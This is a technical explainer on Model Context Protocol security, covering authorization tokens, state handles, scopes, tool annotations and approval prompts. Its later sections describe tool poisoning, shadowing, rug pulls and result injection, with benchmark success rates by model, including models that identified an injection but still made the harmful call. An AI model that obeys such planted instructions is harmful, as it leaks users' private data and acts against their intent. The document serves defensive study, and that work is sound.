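The identity provider must check that the ID token belongs to the client that presents it. Otherwise, an application that got hold of another application's ID token could exchange it for access to Ana's tickets.

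The tracker's authorization server does most of the checking. It must check the document's type, so that nobody can pass off an ID token as an ID-JAG, and confirm that the document names the server as its only audience. The `client_id` must match the client that authenticated in the same request. Anthropic's *Enterprise Managed Auth for connectors* also tells server developers to keep a list of trusted issuers for each customer. If the tracker accepted any customer's identity provider for every account, an administrator at another firm could put Ana's email address in a validly signed assertion and read her firm's tickets.

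Then the authorization server has to decide which of its accounts belongs to Ana. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* recommends the `sub` value as the main identifier, with the email address as a fallback for accounts that existed before the firm adopted EMA. WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026) warns that accounts can be taken over when an email address matches an account with a different `sub`, a case the specification doesn't settle. For example, the firm might give a former employee's email address to a new employee, who would then inherit the old account.

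The tracker server checks the audience of the resulting access token as usual. The extension requires the authorization server to restrict that token to the MCP server named in the `resource` field, but the field is optional. Anthropic notes that some identity providers cannot forward the field and advises authorization servers to accept requests without it. WorkOS suggests choosing a default server or rejecting such requests.

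Sources also disagree about whether a client may use an ID-JAG more than once. Babu calls it one-time in *Your IdP authorized the connection, not the action*, an article for the security vendor SecureAuth. The draft allows a client to submit the same ID-JAG again when its access token expires, but only to the same authorization server. A thief who could also authenticate as the client could therefore reuse a stolen ID-JAG until it expires.

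### What replaces the consent screen

Under EMA, an administrator's policy replaces Ana's approval, so Ana can no longer connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake, and the firm has one record of which connections it allowed. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* says that administrators can require a server to connect only through the identity provider. Without that setting, the ordinary sign-in and its weaknesses may remain alongside EMA.

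The drawback is that Ana no longer sees a page where she might notice and refuse an excessive permission. WorkOS points out that server operators who relied on that page as a safeguard now depend on a console they can neither see nor control.

The identity provider does not receive the tool calls either. It helps issue the access token, but the client then communicates directly with the MCP server. If the hostile ticket led Ana's assistant to read a private file, the identity provider's log would show that the assistant obtained access to the code server, but not which file it read or why. Babu argues that the firm still needs to check each call, and SecureAuth sells a product that does this. The argument does not depend on the product, because the administrator's decision covers every call that the token's scopes permit. An access token issued before a policy change can also remain valid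 after it.

### From the MCP server to an upstream service

Suppose Ana now asks her assistant to read a contract through the document server. Because MCP forbids token passthrough, the server needs another credential for the storage company that holds the files. It has three main options.

With a shared service account, the document server uses the same account for everyone. This is simple to run and works for tasks that don't belong to any one person. But the storage company cannot apply Ana's own file permissions, because it doesn't know that the request is hers. The document server has to check her permissions itself, and if it doesn't, it becomes a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

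When the document server uses a separately granted user token, Ana signs in once at the storage company and approves the server there. The storage company can then enforce her permissions and record her name. But the document server has to store a credential for every user, so a break-in there could expose all of them.

With token exchange, which RFC 8693 standardises, the document server presents proof of Ana's identity to an authorization server and receives a new token for the storage company. The request contains a subject token for Ana and may contain an actor token for the party acting for her. The new token can name the actor in its `act` field.

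For Ana's request, the storage company's log could contain the following names if it records all the identities it receives:

| Credential | User in the log | Application in the log | Actor in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | `docserver-service` | Document server | None |
| Separately granted user token | Ana | Document server | None |
| Token exchange without `act` | Ana | Document server | None |
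| Token exchange with `act` | Ana | Document server | Whichever party `act` names, such as the assistant |

In the first row, investigators would need the document server's log to connect the request to Ana. The second and third rows look the same, although the document server got its credentials differently in each. The storage company can see that an AI assistant was involved only in the last row.

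Token exchange requires an authorization server that the upstream service trusts and that can verify the incoming token. This requirement is easiest to meet when one company runs both services. Services run by different companies can use an ID-JAG, but the document server cannot reuse the one that Ana's client obtained. Parecki and colleagues specify that each further hop needs either a new ID-JAG, issued by an identity provider that the next authorization server trusts, or some other mechanism.

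To get that new ID-JAG, the document server needs an ID token or refresh token of its own to exchange. The identity provider accepts an ID token only from the application it was made for, and Ana's access token for the document server is not an ID token. Ana would therefore have to sign in to the document server through her employer too.

### The user's identity and the agent's

A token with Ana's name in it shows whose permissions apply, but not whether Ana or an agent acting for her made the request. This matters after an incident, when the firm wants to separate her own actions from those her assistant took by following instructions in a ticket.

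The `client_id` field helps a little because it identifies the assistant as an application. But if Ana ran one agent that sorts tickets and another that prepares software releases in the same application, they would share a client identifier. The agents might also work while she is away, and logs would still show her name. For instance, when a user signs in to Claude through an employer, Claude obtains a long-lived refresh token and uses it to request new assertions without involving the user.

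The current ID-JAG draft has room for both identities. Ana would appear in `sub` and the agent in `act`:

```json
{
  "sub": "U019488",
  "client_id": "https://app.example.com/oauth/client-metadata.json",
  "act": { "sub": "ticket-sorting-agent" }
}
```

Parecki and colleagues leave the most difficult part, how the identity provider should validate an actor token and whether it should include `act` in the result, to later extensions. Checking `client_id` does not authenticate the agent named in `act`. The draft warns that a client could combine Ana's valid token with an unrelated or less trusted agent's token and obtain an ID-JAG that overstates what the agent may do. An extension would therefore need rules on which agents may act for which users through which clients. Until one exists, a server that receives an agent's name in `act` needs a separate agreement with the issuer about what the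 name means.

### Handles after the removal of sessions

Identity also has to stay attached to work that takes several calls. Servers used to store progress on this work under the session identifier. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) proposes that they instead return identifiers called handles, which the model passes as ordinary arguments in later calls. For example, a shop's server can return a `basket_id` that the model supplies each time it adds an item.

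A handle identifies stored data but should not by itself grant access to it. Suppose the tracker server lets users export tickets and makes this mistake:

1. Ana's assistant calls `start_export`. The server stores the firm's tickets and returns the handle `export-1042`.
2. Marek, who works for another customer of the tracker, starts his own export and receives `export-1043`.
3. Marek guesses that the previous number belongs to somebody else and calls `read_export` with `export-1042`.
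4. The server checks his access token. It is valid, has the right audience and includes the scope for reading exports.
5. The server looks up the handle and returns the tickets of Ana's firm.

The fault is in the last step, where the server never compares the export's owner with the caller. In simplified code, the lookup and its correction are:

```python
# Unsafe: anyone who knows the handle gets the data
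export = store.get(handle)

# Safer: the verified user is part of the lookup
export = store.get((token.user_id, handle))
```

With the second version, the server searches for `export-1042` among Marek's exports and finds nothing. The user identifier must come from the verified token, because Marek could put any name in an argument. According to the identity-software vendor Descope, the protocol's security guidance is now that servers should store state under a combination of user identifier and handle.

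Random handles stop Marek from guessing a valid one. One reference design for the Agentic AI Foundation uses 128 random bits, which gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. But Marek might instead copy a handle from a shared transcript, a log or an email that Ana's assistant sent after reading a hostile ticket. Handles leak more easily than session identifiers did because they appear in the model's context. The ownership check protects Ana in these cases too.

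It also stops the reverse attack, in which Marek plants his own handle in a ticket so that Ana's assistant adds the firm's data to an export he can read. The server would look for his handle among Ana's exports and not find it.

The check depends on how well the token identifies the caller. If everyone at Ana's firm uses one shared account, the server cannot stop one colleague from accessing another's exports. A server without authentication has no user identifier, so anyone who obtains a handle can use it. If an injected instruction makes Ana's assistant misuse her handle, the check still passes because the call comes from her account.

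### Protecting `requestState`

If Ana asks the assistant to delete three old tickets, the tracker server may require confirmation before it finishes the call. It sends a question for Ana, along with a value called `requestState` that records what the server needs to resume. The client then repeats the call with Ana's answer and this value, so any copy of the server can finish the call without having stored anything.

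The client must return `requestState` unchanged, but the server can't rely on that. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) describes a server that records the current step and the files to delete in plain encoded text. A malicious client changes the step to one after the user's confirmation and names a different file to delete. The server resumes from that step and deletes the wrong file, as if the user had agreed.

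The sample `requestState` in the protocol's release candidate announcement was just as readable. It decodes to a step number and a list of three files, with no protection against changes. The example in the final specification is a placeholder for protected data.

Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) requires servers to treat `requestState` as input from an attacker. If the value affects authorization, access to data or the server's decisions, the server must protect its integrity and reject anything that fails verification. One method is to attach a code computed with a secret key:

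```
tag = HMAC-SHA256(server_key, state)
```

HMAC combines the key with a hash function, so a client without the key cannot produce a valid tag for altered state. The state remains readable, so a server that needs to keep it secret can use authenticated encryption, which also detects changes.

A tag shows that the server created the state, but not that the current caller received it for the current request. The data it protects should therefore also include the user's identity, an expiry time and a digest of the original method and arguments. The specification recommends these fields (SHOULD) but does not require them, although a server that omits the user's identity might accept Ana's state when Marek sends it.

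Even with all of them, the same user can submit the same state twice before it expires. For operations that must happen only once, such as redeeming a voucher, the server must keep its own record of what it has processed. None of this proves that Ana saw the question. Her answer arrives through the client, and a dishonest client can confirm on her behalf.

### Shared caches and request headers

The current revision lets clients, and gateways between clients and servers, cache lists of tools and the contents of resources (data that a server offers for reading). The `ttlMs` field sets how many milliseconds a result may count as fresh, and `cacheScope` determines who may receive the cached copy.

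Under Model Context Protocol, anyone may receive a `"public"` result, but a cache must not share a `"private"` one across authorization contexts, such as different access tokens. Requiring users to sign in does not by itself make a result private. If the tracker marks one of Ana's internal documents as public, a gateway may store it after her authenticated request and serve it to Marek without contacting the tracker again, so the tracker would not check whether he has access.

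A similar mistake with a tool list could reveal administrative tools to ordinary users, although calling them should still fail. The official Python kit reduces this risk by marking results as private with a lifetime of zero by default, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*. Model Context Protocol (2026) also forbids caching the result of a retry that contains `requestState` or the user's answers, because another request may otherwise look identical.

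The headers create a different risk. Under Streamable HTTP, each request must now give its method in `Mcp-Method` and the name of the tool in `Mcp-Name`, so a gateway can enforce rules without reading the message body. Suppose the firm's gateway allows `get_ticket` and blocks `delete_ticket`. A malicious client could put the permitted name in the header and the forbidden one in the body:

```http
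Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: get_ticket

{"method": "tools/call", "params": {"name": "delete_ticket", ...}}
```

The gateway would let the request through, and a server that looked only at the body would delete the ticket. The protocol therefore requires servers to reject requests whose headers and body don't match. A gateway that reads only the headers relies on every server behind it to check that they match. It also can't apply rules to anything that appears only in the body, such as the recipient's address in a `send_mail` call.

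### Whether the stateless design shifts security work to developers

The maintainers removed sessions mainly to make servers easier to run. With sessions, Ana's requests had to return to the same copy of the server, or all copies had to share a session store. Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* (2026) lists request routing, open connections and message replay among the burdens. The maintainers also argue that handles work better than hidden session state because the model can see them and use them across tools.

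The redesign also has some security benefits. Servers may now prompt the user only while processing a client's request, so every prompt follows from something Ana or her agent started. Supabase, whose server already ran without sessions, says the new retry method lets its tools ask for confirmation before a query deletes data.

Backslash Security, a security vendor, objects that the state "just moved into the conversation". It says the protocol used to validate sessions centrally, whereas handles have no built-in tie to a user and each developer validates them differently. Descope counters that the change barely affects servers that already followed the authorization rules. The earlier guidance told developers to store session data under the user's identifier, and the new rule for handles is nearly the same.

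Descope is right that the old protocol did not perform this ownership check for developers, so Backslash Security gives sessions too much credit. But developers now have more work, because every tool that accepts a handle needs the check unless a shared library performs it. Previously, they could put it in the single place where the server loaded a session. The maintainers had the same difficulty with long-running tasks and removed `tasks/list`, the request for a list of existing tasks, because they could not safely limit its results to the right caller without sessions.

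## What a tool call may do and which data it can reach

Even when every identity check succeeds, a call may be able to do far more than the user had in mind. A call's effective authority is what it can do once every limit has taken effect. The credential sets the outer bound. The server's code, the host's policy and any sandbox can narrow it. A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits a program's access to files and the network. An action is possible only if all four permit it:

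```
effective authority = credential ∩ server code ∩ host policy ∩ sandbox
```

The symbol ∩ keeps only the actions that both sides allow. For a local server, the rights of the user's account count as part of the credential, because the process can use them without a token. Ana's firm might set the following limits on her mail server:

| Limit | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Credential | Reading, sending, deleting and forwarding mail, and anything else Ana's account can do on the laptop |
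| Server's code | Sending mail |
| Host's policy | Calls to `send_mail` with recipients at Ana's firm |
| Sandbox | Connections to the mail provider, with no access to Ana's other files |

Together, these four limits allow a call only to send mail to Ana's colleagues. Which limits still apply during an attack depends on what the attacker controls. An instruction hidden in a ticket can change which call the model chooses, but all four limits still apply to that call. If the attacker controls the mail server itself, the server's code no longer limits anything. The server can also act without a call, so the host's policy has no effect. Only the credential and the sandbox still limit the server, which could forward Ana's whole mailbox to a stranger.

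A read-only label does not restrict what a tool can do. If `get_ticket` is labeled read-only but its token also allows deleting tickets, a faulty or hostile server could still delete them. Something has to enforce the label, such as an upstream service that rejects changes made with that token, or a sandbox that lets the process read files but not alter them.

### Why scopes are coarser than tools

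A scope usually covers one kind of operation on one kind of data, and several tools may rely on the same scope. With `tickets:read`, the assistant can read every ticket that Ana's account can open. The scope cannot limit the assistant to the newest ticket, even if that is the only one she wanted.

Developers can give each tool its own scope. *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* (Soormally) describes how this works at WunderGraph, whose software turns a company's data interfaces into MCP tools. A client needs one scope to connect, another to list the tools and a third to call them. It also needs a scope for each tool it calls, such as `employees:read` for `get_employees` or `employees:write` for a tool that updates an employee's mood. A client with a read-only token therefore can't change anything, but the `employees:write` scope doesn't limit which employees' records a client may change.

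A separate scope for every record would make the consent page unreadable. Model Context Protocol lets servers consider a call's arguments when deciding which scopes the call needs, so the tracker could require an extra scope for very large exports. Finer distinctions, such as access to individual records, need checks in the server's code. The project's security guidance lists relying on a token's scopes without such checks as a common mistake.

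### Requesting more scopes during use

The same guidance recommends starting with low-risk scopes and requesting others when a tool first needs them, which is called step-up authorization. Suppose Ana's token includes only `tickets:read` and she asks the assistant to close a ticket. The tracker server refuses the call and gives the missing scope:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
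  scope="tickets:write",
  resource_metadata="https://mcp.tracker.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource"
```

The client adds `tickets:write` to the scopes it requested before and opens the authorization server's page. If Ana approves, the client receives a new token with both scopes and repeats the call.

Soormally's test shows why the client has to add a new scope to the ones it already has. The official TypeScript development kit replaced the old scope with the new one. After the client obtained `employees:write`, it no longer had `employees:read`, so the next read failed and it requested that scope alone. This led to an endless loop of approval requests in the browser. Under the specification at the time, servers were supposed to repeat the scopes a client already had. The 2026-07-28 revision makes the client responsible for including them and recommends a limit on retries.

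Each scope the user approves adds to the token's authority, and the step-up flow doesn't remove the scope after the task. If Ana lets the assistant close one ticket on Monday, a hostile ticket on Friday could get the assistant to use the same permission without a new consent page, provided the client can still renew the token.

An injected instruction can also trigger the request for more authority. Ana would then see a genuine page from the tracker's authorization server requesting `tickets:write`. The page would not show which call needed the scope or what text had led the model to make that call.

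### Tool annotations

Servers can describe a tool's risks through annotations. The protocol defines four that concern behaviour:

| Annotation | What it describes | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes may destroy data | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether a client can safely repeat the same call | No |
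| `openWorldHint` | Whether it deals with outside parties or content | Yes |

The default annotation values, which apply when a server omits them, are the most cautious ones. Many servers provide no annotations, and hosts differ in how strictly they apply the defaults, according to a March review of annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Hosts most often use annotations to decide when to ask the user for confirmation.

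A hostile server could mark a deletion tool as read-only so that a trusting host skips the confirmation. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created MCP, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag that it cannot trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. A host can safely show a warning when an unknown server calls its own tool destructive, but it should not skip a confirmation because that server calls a tool harmless.

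Even an accurate annotation describes only one tool, and a tool marked "read-only" can still leak private data. For example, a tool that fetches a web page changes nothing, but the address it requests can contain text from a private file. Staff at GitHub and OpenAI have proposed annotations that show how trustworthy and sensitive data is. The Model Context Protocol project still listed the proposal as a draft in spring 2026.

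### How harmless servers become dangerous together

An attacker can steal data through prompt injection only if the assistant has access to private data, reads text that the attacker wrote and can send data out. The software developer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta". *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes how the three elements can be in different systems. A support ticket contains the attacker's instruction, a company database holds the data, and a third system sends it to the attacker. The assistant connects systems that the attacker could not have reached directly.

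Each of Ana's three servers supplies one part of this route. The route exists only when the same assistant can use all three, so reviewing the servers one at a time would not reveal it.

Real servers offer more tools, so there are more routes. The following numbers are hypothetical. For simplicity, each tool has only one role, although a real inbox contains both private messages and text from outsiders.

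| Role | Ana's tools | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Return private data | `read_file`, `search_code`, `read_sent_mail`, `get_customer` | 4 |
| Return outsiders' text | `get_ticket`, `get_attachment`, `read_inbox` | 3 |
| Send data outward | `send_mail`, `reply_to_ticket` | 2 |

An attack needs one tool from each row, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations. Blocking a single tool has a different effect in each row:

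| Restriction | Combinations left | Combinations removed |
|---|---|---|
| Block one private-data tool | 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 | 6 |
| Block one tool that returns outsiders' text | 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 | 8 |
| Block one outward tool | 4 × 3 × 1 = 12 | 12 |

Blocking one of the two outward tools removes half of the 24 combinations, more than blocking any other single tool, because that row has the fewest tools. Blocking both removes all 24. But halving the number of combinations doesn't halve the risk, since an attacker needs only one that works.

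Ana also needs `send_mail` to write to Ben. If the host limits it to recipients at her firm, she can still send the summary, and the 12 combinations that use `send_mail` can no longer send text directly to an outsider. The other 12 remain because `reply_to_ticket` sends text to whoever submitted the ticket.

The table leaves out some ways data can leak. Every call to a remote server sends its arguments to the server's operator, so a hostile operator could collect private data through a tool that appears only to search. A tool that runs commands on Ana's laptop may be able to both read files and send them out. Errico and colleagues also describe leaks that involve no attacker, such as when an agent exposes a secret while trying to fix a fault. This kind of accident requires only a source of private data and a way to send it out, and Ana's tools provide 4 × 2 = 8 such pairs.

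A host could track these roles while the assistant works. *MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) presents Tim Kellogg's proposal to mark tools red if they bring in untrusted text and blue if they can perform a critical action. The agent would avoid mixing the two colours. In Ana's case, `get_ticket` would be red and `send_mail` blue, and her request needs both. A strict ban on mixing them would block her request, so the host would have to make an exception for Ben's address or ask her.

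### Controls on individual calls

Hosts, servers and networks can restrict calls in several ways, and each control has access to different information.

| Control | Enforced by | What it can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server and tool allowlist | Host | The chosen server and tool | Arguments, and new code behind an approved name |
| Argument rule | Host, gateway or server | Values such as a recipient or folder | The meaning of free text |
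| Approval per call | Host | Whatever the user can judge from the prompt | Earlier steps that the prompt leaves out |
| Elicitation | Server, through the client | Details of the operation known to the server | Dishonest servers, and why the model made the call |
| Gateway | A proxy between clients and remote servers | Calls that pass through it | Local stdio servers, and the text behind a call |
| File and network isolation | Operating system or container | Files and connections a process uses | Misuse of permitted files and connections |

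An allowlist works best when it includes only the tools the task needs. If the task is to summarise a ticket for Ben, the host could enable only `get_ticket` and `send_mail`, so the model could not read source code. Each entry has to identify both the server and the tool, because two servers may each offer a tool called `search`. The entry should identify the server by its address or package, since the name a server gives itself may not be unique.

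Argument rules can limit what an allowed tool does. A host could restrict Ana's mail to colleagues with a check like this:

```python
recipients = args["to"] + args.get("cc", []) + args.get("bcc", [])
if any(domain(address) != "anasfirm.example" for address in recipients):
    refuse_call()
```

A check that overlooked `bcc` would still let data out through that field. Even a complete check covers only the call the host sends, so a hostile mail server could add another recipient afterwards.

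Elicitation lets a server request information from the user during a call. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines a form mode, in which the client collects the answers, and a URL mode, which sends the user to a web page. Servers must not use forms to request passwords, keys or payment credentials. The document server could use URL mode to have Ana sign in at the storage company without passing her credentials through the assistant. The client must show her which server made the request and the web address's domain, and get her consent before opening the page.

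An honest server can use elicitation to warn Ana about consequences the host doesn't know of, for example that deleting a ticket also deletes its attachments. But the server already has the call's arguments when the question appears, so elicitation cannot stop private data in them from reaching the server. A hostile server can also leave out the question or word it misleadingly.

A gateway can apply one policy to many users and servers and keep a common log. It normally has to parse the message body to read a tool call's arguments, but a server can mark a parameter so that the client also copies its value into a header. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, this works only for text, whole numbers and true-or-false values, so a list of recipients can't be copied this way. The specification also advises against copying sensitive values, because every intermediary can read the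 headers.

In *Where Does MCP Security End?*, Krakauer and Schaad (2026) sorted ten MCP risks identified by the security organisation OWASP by where developers can best address them. They assigned five to the server and two to the gateway. They think the other three, including tool poisoning, would require a change to the protocol. They applied this scheme to one company's file-transfer server, where an attempt to tag untrusted content failed because the protocol had no way to carry or recognise the tags.

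That single case supports their point that a server cannot control how a model reads text. However, their framework leaves out defences in the host, so it understates what is possible without a protocol change. For example, a host can refuse to send mail to an outsider without knowing which sentence prompted the call. A protocol field for tags wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because the model could still follow instructions in the tagged text.

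Isolation matters most for local servers. The project's guidance recommends running them with minimal access to files and the network, and giving users a way to grant more. Roots, a feature deprecated in the current revision, lets the host specify which directories a server should use but doesn't stop the server from opening others. A sandbox enforces such a limit, but the mail server still has to reach the mail provider and can send mail to any address through that provider. Isolating each server also doesn't stop data from moving between servers through the host, which is why Errico and colleagues expect only limited protection from network isolation.

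### User approval and fatigue

Administrators set most of these limits before they know what Ana will ask for. She can compare a proposed call with what she wanted, which is the main argument for asking her to approve each call. This works only if the approval prompt contains the relevant facts and she reads it.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where an ordinary permission prompt leaves out the relevant facts. A user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, and only the earlier steps show that the file contains the full rows.

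In a test of four kinds of prompt, 80 volunteers each saw one kind and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| Information in the prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's original limits and a full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
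| Same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Better prompts reduced unsafe approvals, but even with the best prompt, people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Most of the improvement came from the added facts. The benefit of rearranging them is uncertain, since the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The participants were unpaid volunteers, and the analysis was exploratory.

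The experiment doesn't measure fatigue. Sessions lasted about 20 minutes, and attacks were far more common than one would expect at work. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless calls may well pay less attention to the next one, so these results could overstate how well approval works in daily use.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) provides evidence on approval fatigue from its analysis of 290 reports about agents and file access. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without prompts, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain any code. These reports show how approval fails, but not how often, because they leave out people who turned prompts off and had no trouble.

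*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. It found that users often had to choose between frequent approval prompts and an automatic AI reviewer that they could barely inspect or control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permission setting covered, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance.

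Defenders of approval reply that the fault lies in asking too often and showing too little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several ways to reduce the number of prompts:

- With plan-level approval, the user approves a whole plan instead of each step.
- With sandbox auto-approval, the agent acts freely inside a sandbox, which is safe only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly.
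- With risk-based screening, the host asks only about risky calls.

Only risk-based screening was expected to combine few prompts with high security, and none of the products compared used it. That may have changed, since Michael and Roesner saw signs of automatic review in Claude and Codex shortly after the comparison. Hossain and colleagues also used the monitor behind their best prompt to block calls automatically, which cut the rate of completed unsafe actions from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent.

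Software could also learn to answer permission requests for the user. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports a model that predicted users' permission choices with 94.4% accuracy when it was confident, and with 66.9% accuracy for users with no earlier choices on record. But the accompanying user study found that people grant agents more access than the agents need, so a model that accurately predicts people's choices will also grant too much access.

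The defenders' reply is strongest for tasks that the user can define in advance. Before the model reads the newest ticket, the host could show Ana a plan to read it and send one message to Ben, then refuse any other call. The ticket's author could not influence that plan but could still distort the summary Ben receives. If Ana instead asked the assistant to do whatever the ticket requires, the host could not set the plan beforehand, because it would depend on what a stranger had written.

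## Experiments with hostile tool descriptions and tool results

Ana's hostile ticket reaches the model in a tool result. A hostile server can reach the model earlier, through its tool definitions, which the host loads before Ana asks for anything. Since spring 2025, researchers have tested both routes by giving hostile text to models or complete AI applications and recording the tool calls that follow.

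### Where the hostile text sits and when it acts

Suppose Ana adds a free currency converter, a server from a developer she doesn't know, with a single tool called `convert`. The developer could attack her in four ways:

- **Tool poisoning** uses the tool's own definition. The description of `convert` could claim that the model must first read a key file on Ana's laptop and pass its contents as an extra argument.
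- **Interference with another server's tool**, also called shadowing, is a form of tool poisoning. The description of `convert` could claim that all email must go to a relay address, which belongs to the attacker. The model may then enter that address when it calls `send_mail`.
- **A changed-definition attack**, often called a rug pull, starts with a harmless description. The server replaces it with a hostile one after Ana has approved the tool.
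- **Result injection** uses the text that a tool returns. The hostile ticket works this way through an honest server, and the converter could send an instruction along with an exchange rate.

| Attack | When the model reads the text | Tool calls the attack needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | When the host loads the tool list | A call to the poisoned tool or to another tool that can do the harm |
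| Interference with another server's tool | When the host loads the tool list | A call to the other server's tool |
| Changed-definition attack | When the host loads the changed list | The same as for tool poisoning |
| Result injection | After a tool returns its result | The call that returns the text, and usually a second one that does the harm |

A poisoned tool can cause harm without running because the host puts every tool's description into the model's context. The model reads the description of `convert` even if Ana only wants to send an email. If the model follows the instruction in that description, the harmful call goes to `send_mail`, a tool she trusts, with her valid credential. The log contains one call to the mail server and none to the converter. Removing the definition of `convert` from the context would protect her, but refusing all calls to it would not.

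Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) introduced the term tool poisoning and also described shadowing and rug pulls. The company, which develops security software for agents, demonstrated two attacks on the programming assistant Cursor. In one, a tool for adding numbers got the model to read a private key and pass it to the hostile server as an argument. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog did not show the full argument. In the other, the description of an addition tool redirected email from a trusted mail server to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible but did not measure how often they worked.

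### How often models follow poisoned descriptions

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) added poisoned tools to the tool lists of 45 real MCP servers, which had 353 tools in total. Each test case combined one poisoned tool with an ordinary user request. Language models drafted the cases and the researchers checked them by hand. They report 1,348 cases in the text, but the counts by attack type add up to 1,497.

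An attack succeeded if the model used a legitimate tool to carry out the harmful action. It failed if the model ignored the instruction, called the poisoned tool or explicitly refused. The success rate, which excludes invalid outputs, averaged 36.5% across 20 model settings and was highest for OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%.

Most of the failed attacks therefore did not end in a refusal. In 18.9% of them, the model called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues counted this as a failure because the call would be conspicuous, but it could still send private data to the hostile server.

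The most successful attacks were designed to change an argument in a tool call the user wanted, as in the email demonstration. Their average success rate was 46.7%, compared with 26.7% for attacks designed to make the model call an extra tool during a related task. The researchers suggest that a changed argument is harder to notice because the call still fits the user's request.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't describe current ones. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models on 22–24 July 2026. They ran 45 attack scenarios on each model, using each of eleven agent frameworks (libraries for building AI applications) and OpenAI's programming interface without a framework, for a total of 9,720 combinations.

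Each run connected the model to a hostile server and to an honest one with five tools for files and web requests. The researchers planted a secret in the files and set up a server at the attacker's address to record incoming requests. They counted an attack as successful if that server received a request, or if the model's application sent out a tool call that contained the attacker's address or the secret, or read a planted file. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the 9,215 runs with a verdict, but the rate depended heavily on the model:

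| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Some models now refuse far more often than those in the 2025 study. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused and cited the poisoned description in 223 of 530 runs, or 42%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 17 runs and followed the attack in 77. Claude Sonnet 5 failed ten times, and in four of those cases it described the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

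The low rate for Claude Fable 5 excludes runs in which its provider's content filter blocked the request before the model produced any output. If all of these runs counted as successful attacks, the rate would be 13.5%.

The overall rate of 22.9% combines outcomes of different severity:

| Strongest evidence in the run | Runs | Share of runs with a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful tool call, with no request at the attacker's address | 1,371 | 14.9% |
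| A request at the attacker's address, without the secret | 487 | 5.3% |
| The secret at the attacker's address | 255 | 2.8% |

Confirmed theft was much rarer than the headline figure suggests. But in 1,067 of the runs in the first row, the model called a tool on the hostile server, which only recorded the call and returned a dummy answer. A real attacker would have received whatever the arguments contained, so 2.8% probably underestimates how often data would leak.

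The attack's success also depended on how its instructions were written. Instructions in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance requirement succeeded in 66.0% of runs, while those in the Unicode encoding category failed in all 209 runs.

### Hostile text in tool results

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, included four attacks through results among their 12 attack types:

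- The result imitates the user and announces an urgent new task.
- The result reports a false error that the model can supposedly fix only by following an instruction.
- The result claims that another tool, which is hostile, has replaced this one.
- An honest tool retrieves a document in which an attacker has hidden an instruction.

The first three require a hostile server, but the fourth does not, as Ana's ticket shows. The benchmark runs 2,000 attack instances on about ten models, using 405 real tools. The highest attack success rate was 75.83%. This is not a general rate for result injection, because the benchmark also covers tool names, descriptions and arguments.

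A hostile instruction that works in a tool result may fail in a tool description. Wang and colleagues took hostile texts from InjecAgent, an older benchmark of attacks through tool results, and placed them in tool descriptions. Against Qwen3-8B, these texts succeeded in 0.1% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in none without it. Texts written specifically for descriptions succeeded in 41.8% of cases with reasoning and 14.0% without it.

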